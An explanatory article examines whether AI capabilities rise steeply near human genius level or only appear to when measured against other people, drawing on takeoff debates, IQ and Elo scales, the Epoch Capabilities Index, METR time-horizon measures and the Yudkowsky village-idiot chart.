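# Do AI capabilities rise steeply near human genius level, or only when measured against other humans?

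## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

The capability slope is how much an AI system's capability rises for a given increase in some input, such as computing power, research effort or time. Forecasters disagree about whether this slope steepens sharply as AI nears the level of the best human minds. Some expect that it will, so that a system slightly better than Einstein could do vastly more than he did. Others think the apparent jump comes at least partly from comparing one mind with the rest of humanity, which can make even steady progress look sudden at the top.

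The disagreement is part of a wider debate about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. A takeoff lasting twenty years would be slow, and one lasting two months would be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how each might happen. In the slow version, early AI tools speed up AI research a little, and later systems do most of the research themselves. In the fast version, a single key insight might suddenly take AI from far below human level to human level.

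Many arguments for a fast takeoff depend on feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, credits the idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then build a better successor, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The narrower question here is whether capability would climb steeply around the top of the human range even if no AI ever helped to improve AI.

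### The 2024 exchange

That version of the question comes from *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024), a post by Towards Keeperhood on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The post claims that around Einstein's level, relatively small differences in intelligence bring large differences in what a person can accomplish, and that in at least some kinds of mind, small changes to the design bring large changes in intelligence. The evidence was mostly Einstein, who got far ahead of other theoretical physicists even though his brain was much like theirs. Towards Keeperhood concluded that AI capabilities would probably "cascade" on reaching that level, but acknowledged that AI improving AI may matter more.

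The question comes from a reader's comment on *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*. The reader asked whether capabilities really rise very quickly around genius level, or whether capability measured against other people rises, "by definition", only at the human frontier, the level of the best humans. The reader argued that Einstein was somewhat more insightful than anyone else and so got to a lot of undiscovered physics first, but that this "says almost nothing about absolute capabilities of intelligence."

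The phrase "by definition" is too strong if taken literally. A relative measure is any measure that compares an agent with other agents, and many such measures rise across the whole range of ability. A chess player who climbs from the middle of the field to the top tenth has gained on other people without coming near the champion. But a lead over everybody, and with it the chance to be first to a discovery, can grow only at the top. If the objection is limited to that kind of lead, it is serious. On this view, the facts about Einstein are correct but don't show how steeply ability, or anything else with an absolute measure, was rising.

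Another reader in the same comments leaned towards agreeing with the post, said they had made a similar argument before, and would bet on the slope "being very steep inside the human intelligence level". Taken literally, this places the steep part within the range from the least to the most able humans at a task, not just at the last step before Einstein.

### Four quantities under one word

Words such as "intelligence" and "capability" refer to at least four different things in this debate: the inputs that go into a mind, its underlying ability, its success on particular tasks, and its effects on the world.

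Inputs are the resources developers use, mainly computing power ("compute"), data, researchers' effort and money. Compute alone is a poor way to compare inputs across years, because newer algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, the amount of computation a fixed older method would need to match a model's performance. If developers use ten times the computation and an algorithm three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. These figures grow so fast that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

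Underlying ability is whatever general skill lies behind performance on many different tasks. Nobody observes it directly, so the usual stand-in for humans is IQ. IQ scores are based on the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that adult height also roughly follows, with most people near the middle and few at either end. Test designers commonly set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the unit of spread on the curve, at 15. A score of 115 is one standard deviation above average and higher than about 84% of people's scores, while a score of 130 is higher than about 98%. Because the scale measures how unusual a person is, it doesn't justify calling someone with an IQ of 150 one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

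Machine intelligence is hard to quantify because it has no natural unit. In the comments on *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, another forum post, one participant imagined an AI with ten times average human intelligence, and another replied that the phrase had no clear meaning. The first cited the "10x engineer", a common expression in the software industry. But employers measure such an engineer by output or money, and the engineer might be only slightly cleverer than their colleagues. Some modellers avoid the difficulty by leaving ability out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that recent economic models of AI feedback often track how efficiently AI uses compute, which amounts to counting more workers of the same quality rather than smarter ones.

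Success on tasks is easier to define. It could be measured as the share of a fixed set of mathematics problems that a system solves. This measure is absolute because the score does not depend on how anyone else performs. Results in the world, such as discoveries, profits or political power, nearly always depend on what others have already done. A physicist who worked out special relativity from scratch today would show the same ability as Einstein did in 1905, but would not have discovered anything new.

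A slope relates two of these quantities, and "steep" has no meaning until both have names. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives an example with both named. If accuracy means the reciprocal of a model's error on test data, then accuracy rises as the 1/20th power of the compute that goes into the model:

accuracy ∝ compute^(1/20)

Ten times the compute then improves accuracy by about 12%, and doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute (2 to the power of 20). That slope is very shallow, but exam success could still rise steeply with accuracy, or revenue with exam success.

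The 2024 post makes claims about several of these relations. Its main claim links ability to results. Its claim about small design changes links an input to ability, but that input is the inborn settings that make one brain differ from another, not compute. Towards Keeperhood compares a brain whose settings fall 6.4 standard deviations above average with one at 5.4, and describes the difference as a smaller change than doubling training compute. On a normal curve, about one person in 30 million reaches 5.4 and about one in 13 billion reaches 6.4, which is fewer than one person now alive. These odds measure how rare such brains are, but not how large a physical change separates them or how much compute would produce the same improvement in a machine.

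Even a steady rise in ability can produce a jump in success on hard problems. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong essay of 2026, models the chance of success on any single task as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability from near zero to near certainty. On the essay's rough estimate, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 50 IQ points. If most very smart people have less than a 5% chance of solving a problem, a mind perhaps 30 points higher would have a better than even chance, at least ten times theirs. The discussion beneath the essay adds that the first minds able to handle a new level of difficulty will probably find many easy problems there, because nobody before them could reach that level, while people have already solved most of the obvious problems at lower levels.

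We can call this last step the frontier effect. Some gains appear only once an agent passes everyone else, because others have already done what they could. This gives a mechanism for the claim in the 2024 comment. Discoveries do increase steeply at that point, even though ability has risen with compute at the same rate throughout.

### Three hypotheses

Three different accounts of the slope are in play, and each has its own consequences for AI.

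1. The narrow-range hypothesis holds that the whole human range is small in terms of the inputs AI developers spend, so AI crosses all of it fast. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea famous with a chart that places the village idiot almost next to Einstein.
2. The steep-top hypothesis holds that the slope is moderate through most of the human range and steepens only near the top. This is the position of the 2024 post.
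3. The measurement hypothesis holds that the slope is steady throughout, and that the steepness comes from the measure, above all from measures that reward being ahead of everyone else.

Suppose researchers draw up a fixed list of problems, from school exercises to questions at the edge of current knowledge, and track an AI's score as effective compute grows. If the range of human ability is narrow, the AI needs little extra compute to go from a weak human's score to the best human's. If progress is steep only near the top, the AI needs a great deal of compute to get from average to expert, and then surprisingly little to pass the best human. If the slope is steady, the score does not accelerate near the level of the best humans, but a separate count of problems the AI was first to solve stays near zero for years and then rises sharply.

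Whether the human range is "narrow", like whether progress is "steep", depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes performance, meaning how well a mind does on some intuitive scale, from development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that does so well. People who think the range is narrow often argue that if only a few small biological differences separate the dullest person from the brightest, then getting a machine from one level to the other should take little engineering. AI Impacts disputes this, in part because programs took decades to cross the human range in several games, but acknowledges that board games may be unusual.

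The same estimate can make the human range look wide or narrow, depending on what it is compared with. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* puts the span from three standard deviations below the human average to three above at close to two orders of magnitude of effective compute. The author found that surprisingly wide, since adult heights and weights vary by far less than a hundredfold. But the essay also puts the growth of effective compute at about one order of magnitude a year. At that pace AI would cross the span in about two years, which many people would call fast. The conversion from compute to IQ points behind these figures is partly guesswork. The author's range is 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude, so the crossing could take anywhere from about one year to nearly four.

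Different hypotheses may hold for different tasks. AI could pass quickly through the human range in image recognition but take decades to do so in chess. The steep-top and measurement hypotheses can also both be partly true of a single task. Ability might rise somewhat faster near the top, and the frontier effect might then turn that modest difference into an enormous lead in discoveries. Einstein's record would fit such a mixture, so the either-or question put to the 2024 post may have no one-word answer. The jump could also do harm even if the measurement hypothesis is true. If only one AI can break a certain cipher, it has real power over everyone who relies on that cipher, even if its skill grew gradually.

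### Why the answer matters

The question matters in practice because the answer affects how much warning society would get before AI surpasses all humans. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that larger jumps in capability between successive models would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of AIs of intermediate power. A narrow range of human ability would have a similar effect, since little time would pass between AI that is useful and AI that outclasses everyone.

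A steep rise near genius level would be harder to foresee because it would follow years of steady progress. Gloor (2024) raised this possibility in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, arguing that gradual progress before AI transforms the world does not guarantee gradual progress all the way to the end. Towards Keeperhood concluded from this possibility that forecasts based on compute are unlikely to work, and urged developers to watch performance during training and stop for an audit whenever it climbs unusually fast. If capabilities rise steadily instead, people could see genius-level AI coming well ahead of time from scores on absolute tests, and those caught by surprise would be the ones who waited for AI to make its own discoveries.

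## How does the choice of measure change the slope?

A graph of AI capability may curve upward near the top of the human range because of something in the AI, or only because of the scale chosen for the vertical axis. Psychologists faced the same problem when measuring sensation. In the 1930s a British committee debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes people can make to the numbers while keeping the scale valid.

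Numbers on a nominal scale are only labels, like those on football shirts. Numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any numbers will do as long as harder minerals get higher ones. Equal differences on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, stand for equal amounts, and people can change only the unit and the zero point. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so people can change only the unit.

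Different claims about AI progress require different kinds of scale. An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is more capable than another. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the sizes of two gains. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

An ordinal scale records only the order of the models, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose five models released in successive years score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Scores of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 would rank them the same way but make progress appear to accelerate, and scores of 50, 75, 88, 94 and 97 would make it appear to slow. The claim that capabilities rise more steeply near the top therefore can't be true or false without a scale on which the differences between scores are meaningful.

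Stevens described intelligence tests as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and warned that averages and standard deviations calculated from them are inaccurate to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. But he didn't want to ban these calculations, because they often led to useful results.

Whether a measure is relative or absolute does not determine its type of scale. A percentile is relative and ordinal. An exam mark is absolute, and marks themselves form a ratio scale, but they are usually at best an ordinal measure of the underlying skill. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

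### A steady gain in a field of a million

In a hypothetical field of one million people, ability follows a normal curve. An AI starts at the field's average and gains one standard deviation (SD) of ability every year.

| Year | SDs above average | Percentile | Expected number of people above the AI | Factor by which that number fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 500,000 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 84 | 159,000 | 3 |
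| 2 | 2 | 97.7 | 22,750 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 99.87 | 1,350 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 99.997 | 32 | 43 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.99997 | 0.3 | 110 |

The AI improves by the same amount each year, but its percentile rises sharply in the first year, when it overtakes about 341,000 people, and barely moves after the third. Its rank improves faster each year when measured proportionally, with the number of people ahead of it falling by a factor of 3 in the first year and by a factor of 110 in the fifth.

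The contrast is sharpest for the chance that the AI is ahead of everybody. If the million people are independent draws from the normal curve, that chance stays near zero for four years, then rises from about 3% after four and a half years to 98% a year later. The timing also depends on how many people the AI is compared with. Among only 100 people, it would have an even chance of being first after about two and a half years, compared with nearly five among a million.

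This numerical example of the frontier effect shows that steady growth is enough to produce a sudden lead, but not that real growth is steady. It assumes that one SD is the same amount of ability everywhere on the curve, which is true of IQ only by construction. As Lewis explains, the makers of classical IQ tests rank people by their total scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve. Forecasters who extrapolate SDs will disagree with those who extrapolate ranks about what comes after the best human, and we can't use the IQ scale to tell who is right.

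### Opponents and questions

Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, which rises to 0.64 for a player with a lead of 100 Elo points and 0.91 for one with a lead of 400. A given lead predicts the same score for beginners and grandmasters, so Elo is an interval scale for the odds of winning. Lewis notes that a simple conversion gives a ratio scale, on which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent, and a player who always loses has a strength of zero.

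A chess player's rating comes from results against a pool of rivals, so it doesn't measure how close the player's moves are to the best possible ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans in general are bad at chess and that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays far better.

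Elo can still rate machines that are better than the best human, as long as they play each other, but the ratings become harder to interpret. The top chess engines never lose to people, and according to Lewis they would draw endlessly with one another from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start games from positions that favour one side to tell the engines apart. It is debatable whether the results still measure skill at ordinary chess. A gap in Elo also doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in ability outside the contest. For example, a model that beats another 99.9% of the time in programming contests is not a thousand times better at programming.

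Item response theory, the mathematics behind many modern exams, replaces the opponent with a question. In its simplest form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. These chances follow an S-shaped logistic curve, whose formula is the same as Elo's apart from the choice of units. The task is an absolute standard, because one person's success on a question doesn't depend on how anyone else does. But testers estimate the difficulties from the answers of a pool of test-takers. If nobody in the pool can answer a question, the testers learn that it is hard but not how hard. The scale can extend past the best human only if some of the test-takers are machines that outperform that person.

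Most versions of the theory add a number for how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. This makes the model fit better, but a given gain in ability no longer changes the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The size of a "unit" of ability therefore depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

Test designers can choose where scores rise steeply by choosing how hard the questions are. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that if a test's questions all have about the same difficulty, scores change a lot with ability near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. A test of only research-level problems will therefore show years of near-zero scores and then a rapid climb around expert level, even if ability rises at a constant rate. Such a climb is poor evidence that AI capabilities themselves rise steeply near human genius level.

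Long tasks make the curve even steeper, because one mistake can ruin the whole task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and every step must succeed. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The improvement is small when measured by single steps, but measured by finished tasks, the system goes from useless to reliable. This steepness is real for anyone who needs the finished work, but it comes from the structure of the task and could appear at any level of ability, including well below genius.

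### An index built from many tests

No single test is wide enough to follow AI from its early failures to expert level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. It treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a question:

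score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic curve. Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and each model has one capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores from 179 models. Because many sets of values fit equally well, Ho and colleagues had to choose the zero and the unit themselves, using an older benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI later chose different anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

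According to Epoch AI, differences between scores on its index are meaningful, but a single score is not. A rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI is thus treating the index as an interval scale, and if it is one, it could show whether progress steepens.

Lewis disputes that claim, arguing that the equal steps come from the assumed logistic curve, much as the equal steps of IQ come from the bell curve. On any one benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would give different steps. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, the scale is only ordinal. Lewis concedes that swapping one curve for another would usually not change the broad picture, and reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models'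 index values and their rank order.

His more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow bands of difficulty, the index could still rise in a straight line. The formula can detect this in principle, but only by relying on the same assumption about the shape of the curve.

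The index is calculated from AI models' results on the tests people have chosen to give them. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may change when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model. Because the index doesn't use human performance, it has no built-in ceiling and is useful above the human frontier. But it needs tests that the best models still partly fail, and some way of knowing the right answers. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates were least certain for the hardest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

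### Human hours and human money

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long people take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to AI systems and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then fitted this formula for each system:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

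Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the system's "time horizon", and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Time has a true zero and a fixed unit, so a horizon of four hours is twice a horizon of two, but the system may not be twice as capable. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) cautions that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate, partly because a system that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

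The horizon and the Epoch index give very different pictures of the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts their capability scale into time horizons fairly well:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Each gain of 0.55 units, about a year's progress when they wrote, multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so a straight line in units is an exponential curve in the horizon. Lewis argues that the straight line is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone might take seconds over a multiplication and weeks over a question from a doctoral exam. He also compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.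 Lewis admits that someone could accept this conclusion and hold that time is the true measure of ability, but few people would describe the two models that way.

The length of a task in hours also depends on which humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, so a "two-hour task" could take ten minutes for somebody who knows the code. And a task has a length only if some human can finish it. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915, and there may be no answer. METR runs short of tasks well before that point. No task in its suite took people more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons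 of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

One proposed variant makes the comparison with humans more direct, and shows how a relative measure can explode. Human success also falls as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than the human baseline, which is the point where the two success curves cross. On METR's data this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. If h and β describe the AI, and H and B describe the humans in the same way, the curves cross at:

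log t = (β log h − B log H) / (β − B)

As the rate at which the AI's success falls off approaches the humans' rate, β approaches B and the denominator approaches zero. If h is already longer than H, the crossing point then goes to infinity. This has nearly happened. A follow-up post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. A modest change in the AI's reliability produced an absurd change in the measure because the AI had caught up with the people in the comparison.

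In July 2026 METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where the aim is to keep improving a result. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement, with the agent more cost-effective below it and the humans above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. From interviews with leading contestants, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by 1%. METR let agents spend up to $10,000 each. They found some ways to reduce the training time early on but produced few good ideas after that. The resulting expenditure horizon was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

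Training time is an absolute measure that anyone can check with a clock. But the horizon depends heavily on how much human progress costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon would fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. At $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400.

Near the human frontier, the expenditure horizon has the same weakness as the crossing point of the two success curves, because it exists only while agents run out of improvements faster than people do. METR acknowledges that there will be no crossing once this stops being true, and suggests measuring what agents achieve per dollar instead. This measure would need no human comparison and could continue past the best human performance without a jump.

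### Training loss and the logarithm of compute

Training loss comes closest to a measure with no humans or rivals in it. A language model learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text, and the loss is a penalty for surprise:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to what actually came next)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, though no real text is perfectly predictable. The formula stays the same when a model becomes better than people at prediction, so the loss keeps its meaning beyond that point.

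It is much less clear how much a given drop in loss matters. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is measured on a ratio scale and is somewhat related to intelligence, although nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast makes a person twice as clever. A smooth fall in loss is good evidence that prediction is improving smoothly, but many discoveries could still come in a short time.

The slope also depends on how the horizontal axis is scaled. Compute is on a ratio scale, so researchers may plot either the raw amount or the number of tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, progress looks steady when plotted against the number of tenfold increases. It slows drastically when plotted against raw compute, because each step takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before. Anyone who claims that the slope is steep or flat has to specify which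 scale they mean.

A 2026 LessWrong essay equates a tenfold increase in effective compute with roughly 50 IQ points. Its author accepts that any order-preserving scale of intelligence is formally valid, but argues that the logarithm of compute and data is the most informative one. The chance of success on a typical test follows a symmetrical S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and a lopsided curve when plotted against raw compute. Human IQ tests show a similar pattern. Scores based on item response theory have a nearly linear relationship to scores based on the bell curve between about IQ 70 and 145. The author infers that the IQ scale is also roughly logarithmic in compute.

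The essay's S-curve for a single task implies that about every 26 IQ points multiply the odds of success by ten. A mind that starts with a 0.01% chance of success would rise to 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91% over five steps of 26 points. Nearly all the visible progress comes in the last two or three steps. Differences in IQ would then work like differences in Elo, with a 100-point lead giving the same advantage anywhere on the scale. Raising a system from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take about 18 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

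A reader of the essay objected that these S-curves come from how people design tests. Nobody publishes a benchmark that AI has already mastered, and designers make tests hard enough to last a while, so the curves might look the same no matter how fast AI was improving. The author replied that the logarithm gives the simplest description of the data. Simplicity is a fair reason to prefer a scale, but it doesn't prove that equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of intelligence. The link to human IQ is weaker still, because it depends on the S-curves of people and machines having matching widths. The author suggests an experiment to check whether they match, but knows of nobody who has run it properly.

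### Does intelligence have a single order?

All these scales assume that what they measure can be ranked from lower to higher. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence in general cannot. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and there are countless possible goals and environments, with no neutral way to weigh one against another. Researchers could combine many tests into a single score, but different and equally defensible weights could give a very different result. Human abilities may correlate closely enough for IQ to be useful within our species, but AI is what they call "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. If they are right, general intelligence lacks even an ordinal scale, and the question of how steeply it rises near Einstein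 has no answer.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. A single score can't rank people higher on the puzzles and AI higher on the science questions, so the paper scores four skills separately. It found that by the end of August 2026, the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge but were still behind human experts on abstract puzzles. The data were thin, with results for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently.

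Researchers can still measure slopes one task at a time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out counting the games a program wins or the seconds it takes to train a model. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that narrow measures are more reliable within their own domain than broad ones are within theirs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fitted separate time-horizon trends for different kinds of work and found that they were similarly exponential, even though the horizons themselves differed widely.

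Ranking can be hard even within a single subject. According to the same forum post, some models solve fewer of the easier problems on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, than other models do, but more of the hardest ones. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points might come from broad progress or from one new technique that solves 60 similar problems.

The reply works as a defense of the claim about Einstein, which was mainly about theoretical physics. But accepting it means giving up the idea that AI reaches genius level at a single moment. A system could pass the best physicists at calculation years before it matches them at choosing which question to work on, and each skill would have its own slope.

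## How wide is the range of human ability?

The chart behind the narrow-range hypothesis puts every mind on a single line. Yudkowsky describes two versions in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The everyday version has the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. In the version he prefers, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

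Yudkowsky's reason is that human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps only minor genetic differences separate them. The difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater. He adds that a chimp couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

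The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to what each of them could imagine at the far end of the scale. He had read science fiction about planet-sized computers since the age of twelve, and all humans seem about equally intelligent compared with those.

He admits that fiction isn't evidence, but he also makes an argument that doesn't rely on fiction. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, so there is little reason to expect it to be close to the best possible brain for physics. People need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that never wasted a moment could have 5,760 of them in a month of sixteen-hour days, but humans can't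 use their brains that efficiently.

### One chart, two claims

Readers have concluded from the chart that minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible, and that AI will pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The 2008 essay argues for the first conclusion but gives no timeline for the second. To draw the second, a reader has to assume that distance along the line measures engineering effort or years.

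Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, read the chart that way in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He writes that people tend to imagine AI reaching the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the chart is right and AI meets the first two dates, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

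The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, according to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The website organism.earth quotes Bostrom as writing that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds".

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis agrees that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny beside the difference between man and mouse, but he denies that AI must therefore take much longer to get from mouse to man than from the average man to Einstein. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes everyone shares, because minds like his are rare. Getting from one design to a similar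 one can still take a long search, just as knowing one password doesn't make it easy to guess another that differs by only a few characters.

Davis also questions what extra intelligence would achieve. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no comparable advantage in power.

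The claim that there is room above human ability has met less resistance, but some doubt it. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI could one day run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. That might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. But pocket calculators have outperformed everyone at arithmetic for decades, so there can't be such a wall just above human level at every task.

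### Similar brains, unequal performance

Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered the forecast with evidence that people with very similar brains perform very differently. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the largest group. Programmers are also said to differ by a factor of ten, though this is disputed. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

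These comparisons cover only people skilled enough to be in the field, who are usually better at the work than people in general, so the gap between the best of them and an average person should be even larger. Human performance goes down to zero, because some people in comas can do almost nothing. Grace's impression is that people are spread over the whole range from there to world champion, with no large gap between those who can't do a task and everyone else.

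Physical abilities can be measured in clearer units than mental ones. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, even though their bodies have nearly the same design. The similarity of human brains therefore doesn't show that people's mental abilities are close together.

Putnam scores are a poor measure of the size of the gap in ability, because a good mathematics student and someone who has never studied the subject can both score zero on such a hard test. Running speed is an absolute measure with a true zero, but training accounts for much of the difference between runners, especially over a mile. AI Impacts acknowledges the same problem with mental work, where large gaps may come from learning, from skills that have little to do with thinking, or from a mixture of weakly related abilities. All of this evidence covers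 only the human range, so it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim that there is a lot of room above it.

In 2008, a reader raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky, pointing out that a chart of the effort needed to design a mind might look very different from a chart of what the mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky doubted that the two would differ as much as his critics thought, but conceded that his ordering was less obvious for accomplishments. He also noted that the choice of scale can make Einstein's lead over the village idiot as large as anyone likes, for example by counting how many times each has invented general relativity. He wanted to know whether a scale that seemed natural to a chimp or a superintelligence would also put Einstein so far ahead.

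He imagined a virus that killed so many people with high IQs that the whole curve of ability moved down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who might have managed a McDonald's in the old world. Teachers would have called them bright from an early age, and universities would have trained them for the empty jobs. Part of the difference between a physicist and a restaurant manager therefore comes from their rank among the people around them. This supports the measurement hypothesis as much as it supports a narrow human range, because both allow a small difference in ability to lead to very different lives.

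### What differences between people reveal about engineering

Grace's other reply is to the inference that similar brains mean easy engineering. Her argument starts with mutations, which are changes in DNA. Mutations that affect the brain usually make it work worse, because a random change to a complicated machine is much more likely to break something than to improve it. If intelligence helps people survive and have children, people with these mutations leave slightly fewer descendants, and natural selection gradually removes the mutations. But new ones appear in every generation, so the population never gets rid of them all.

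The two processes eventually balance. In the simplest textbook model, a harmful mutation settles at this frequency:

frequency = rate at which the mutation appears / share of offspring it costs its carriers

If a mutation appears in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene per generation and reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%, about one in 1,000 copies of the gene will have it. Many such mutations exist, and some people inherit more of them than others, so people differ in mental ability.

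Under this explanation, people would differ in intelligence just as much whether the next improvement to the brain were easy to find or nearly impossible. The variation we see is therefore almost no evidence of how hard it would be to design a better brain.

AI Impacts argues that breaking a random piece of a machine can often make it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has nearly the same structure as a healthy one, but it doesn't follow that an AI at the level of a brain-dead person would need only a little more work to reach the level of a healthy person.

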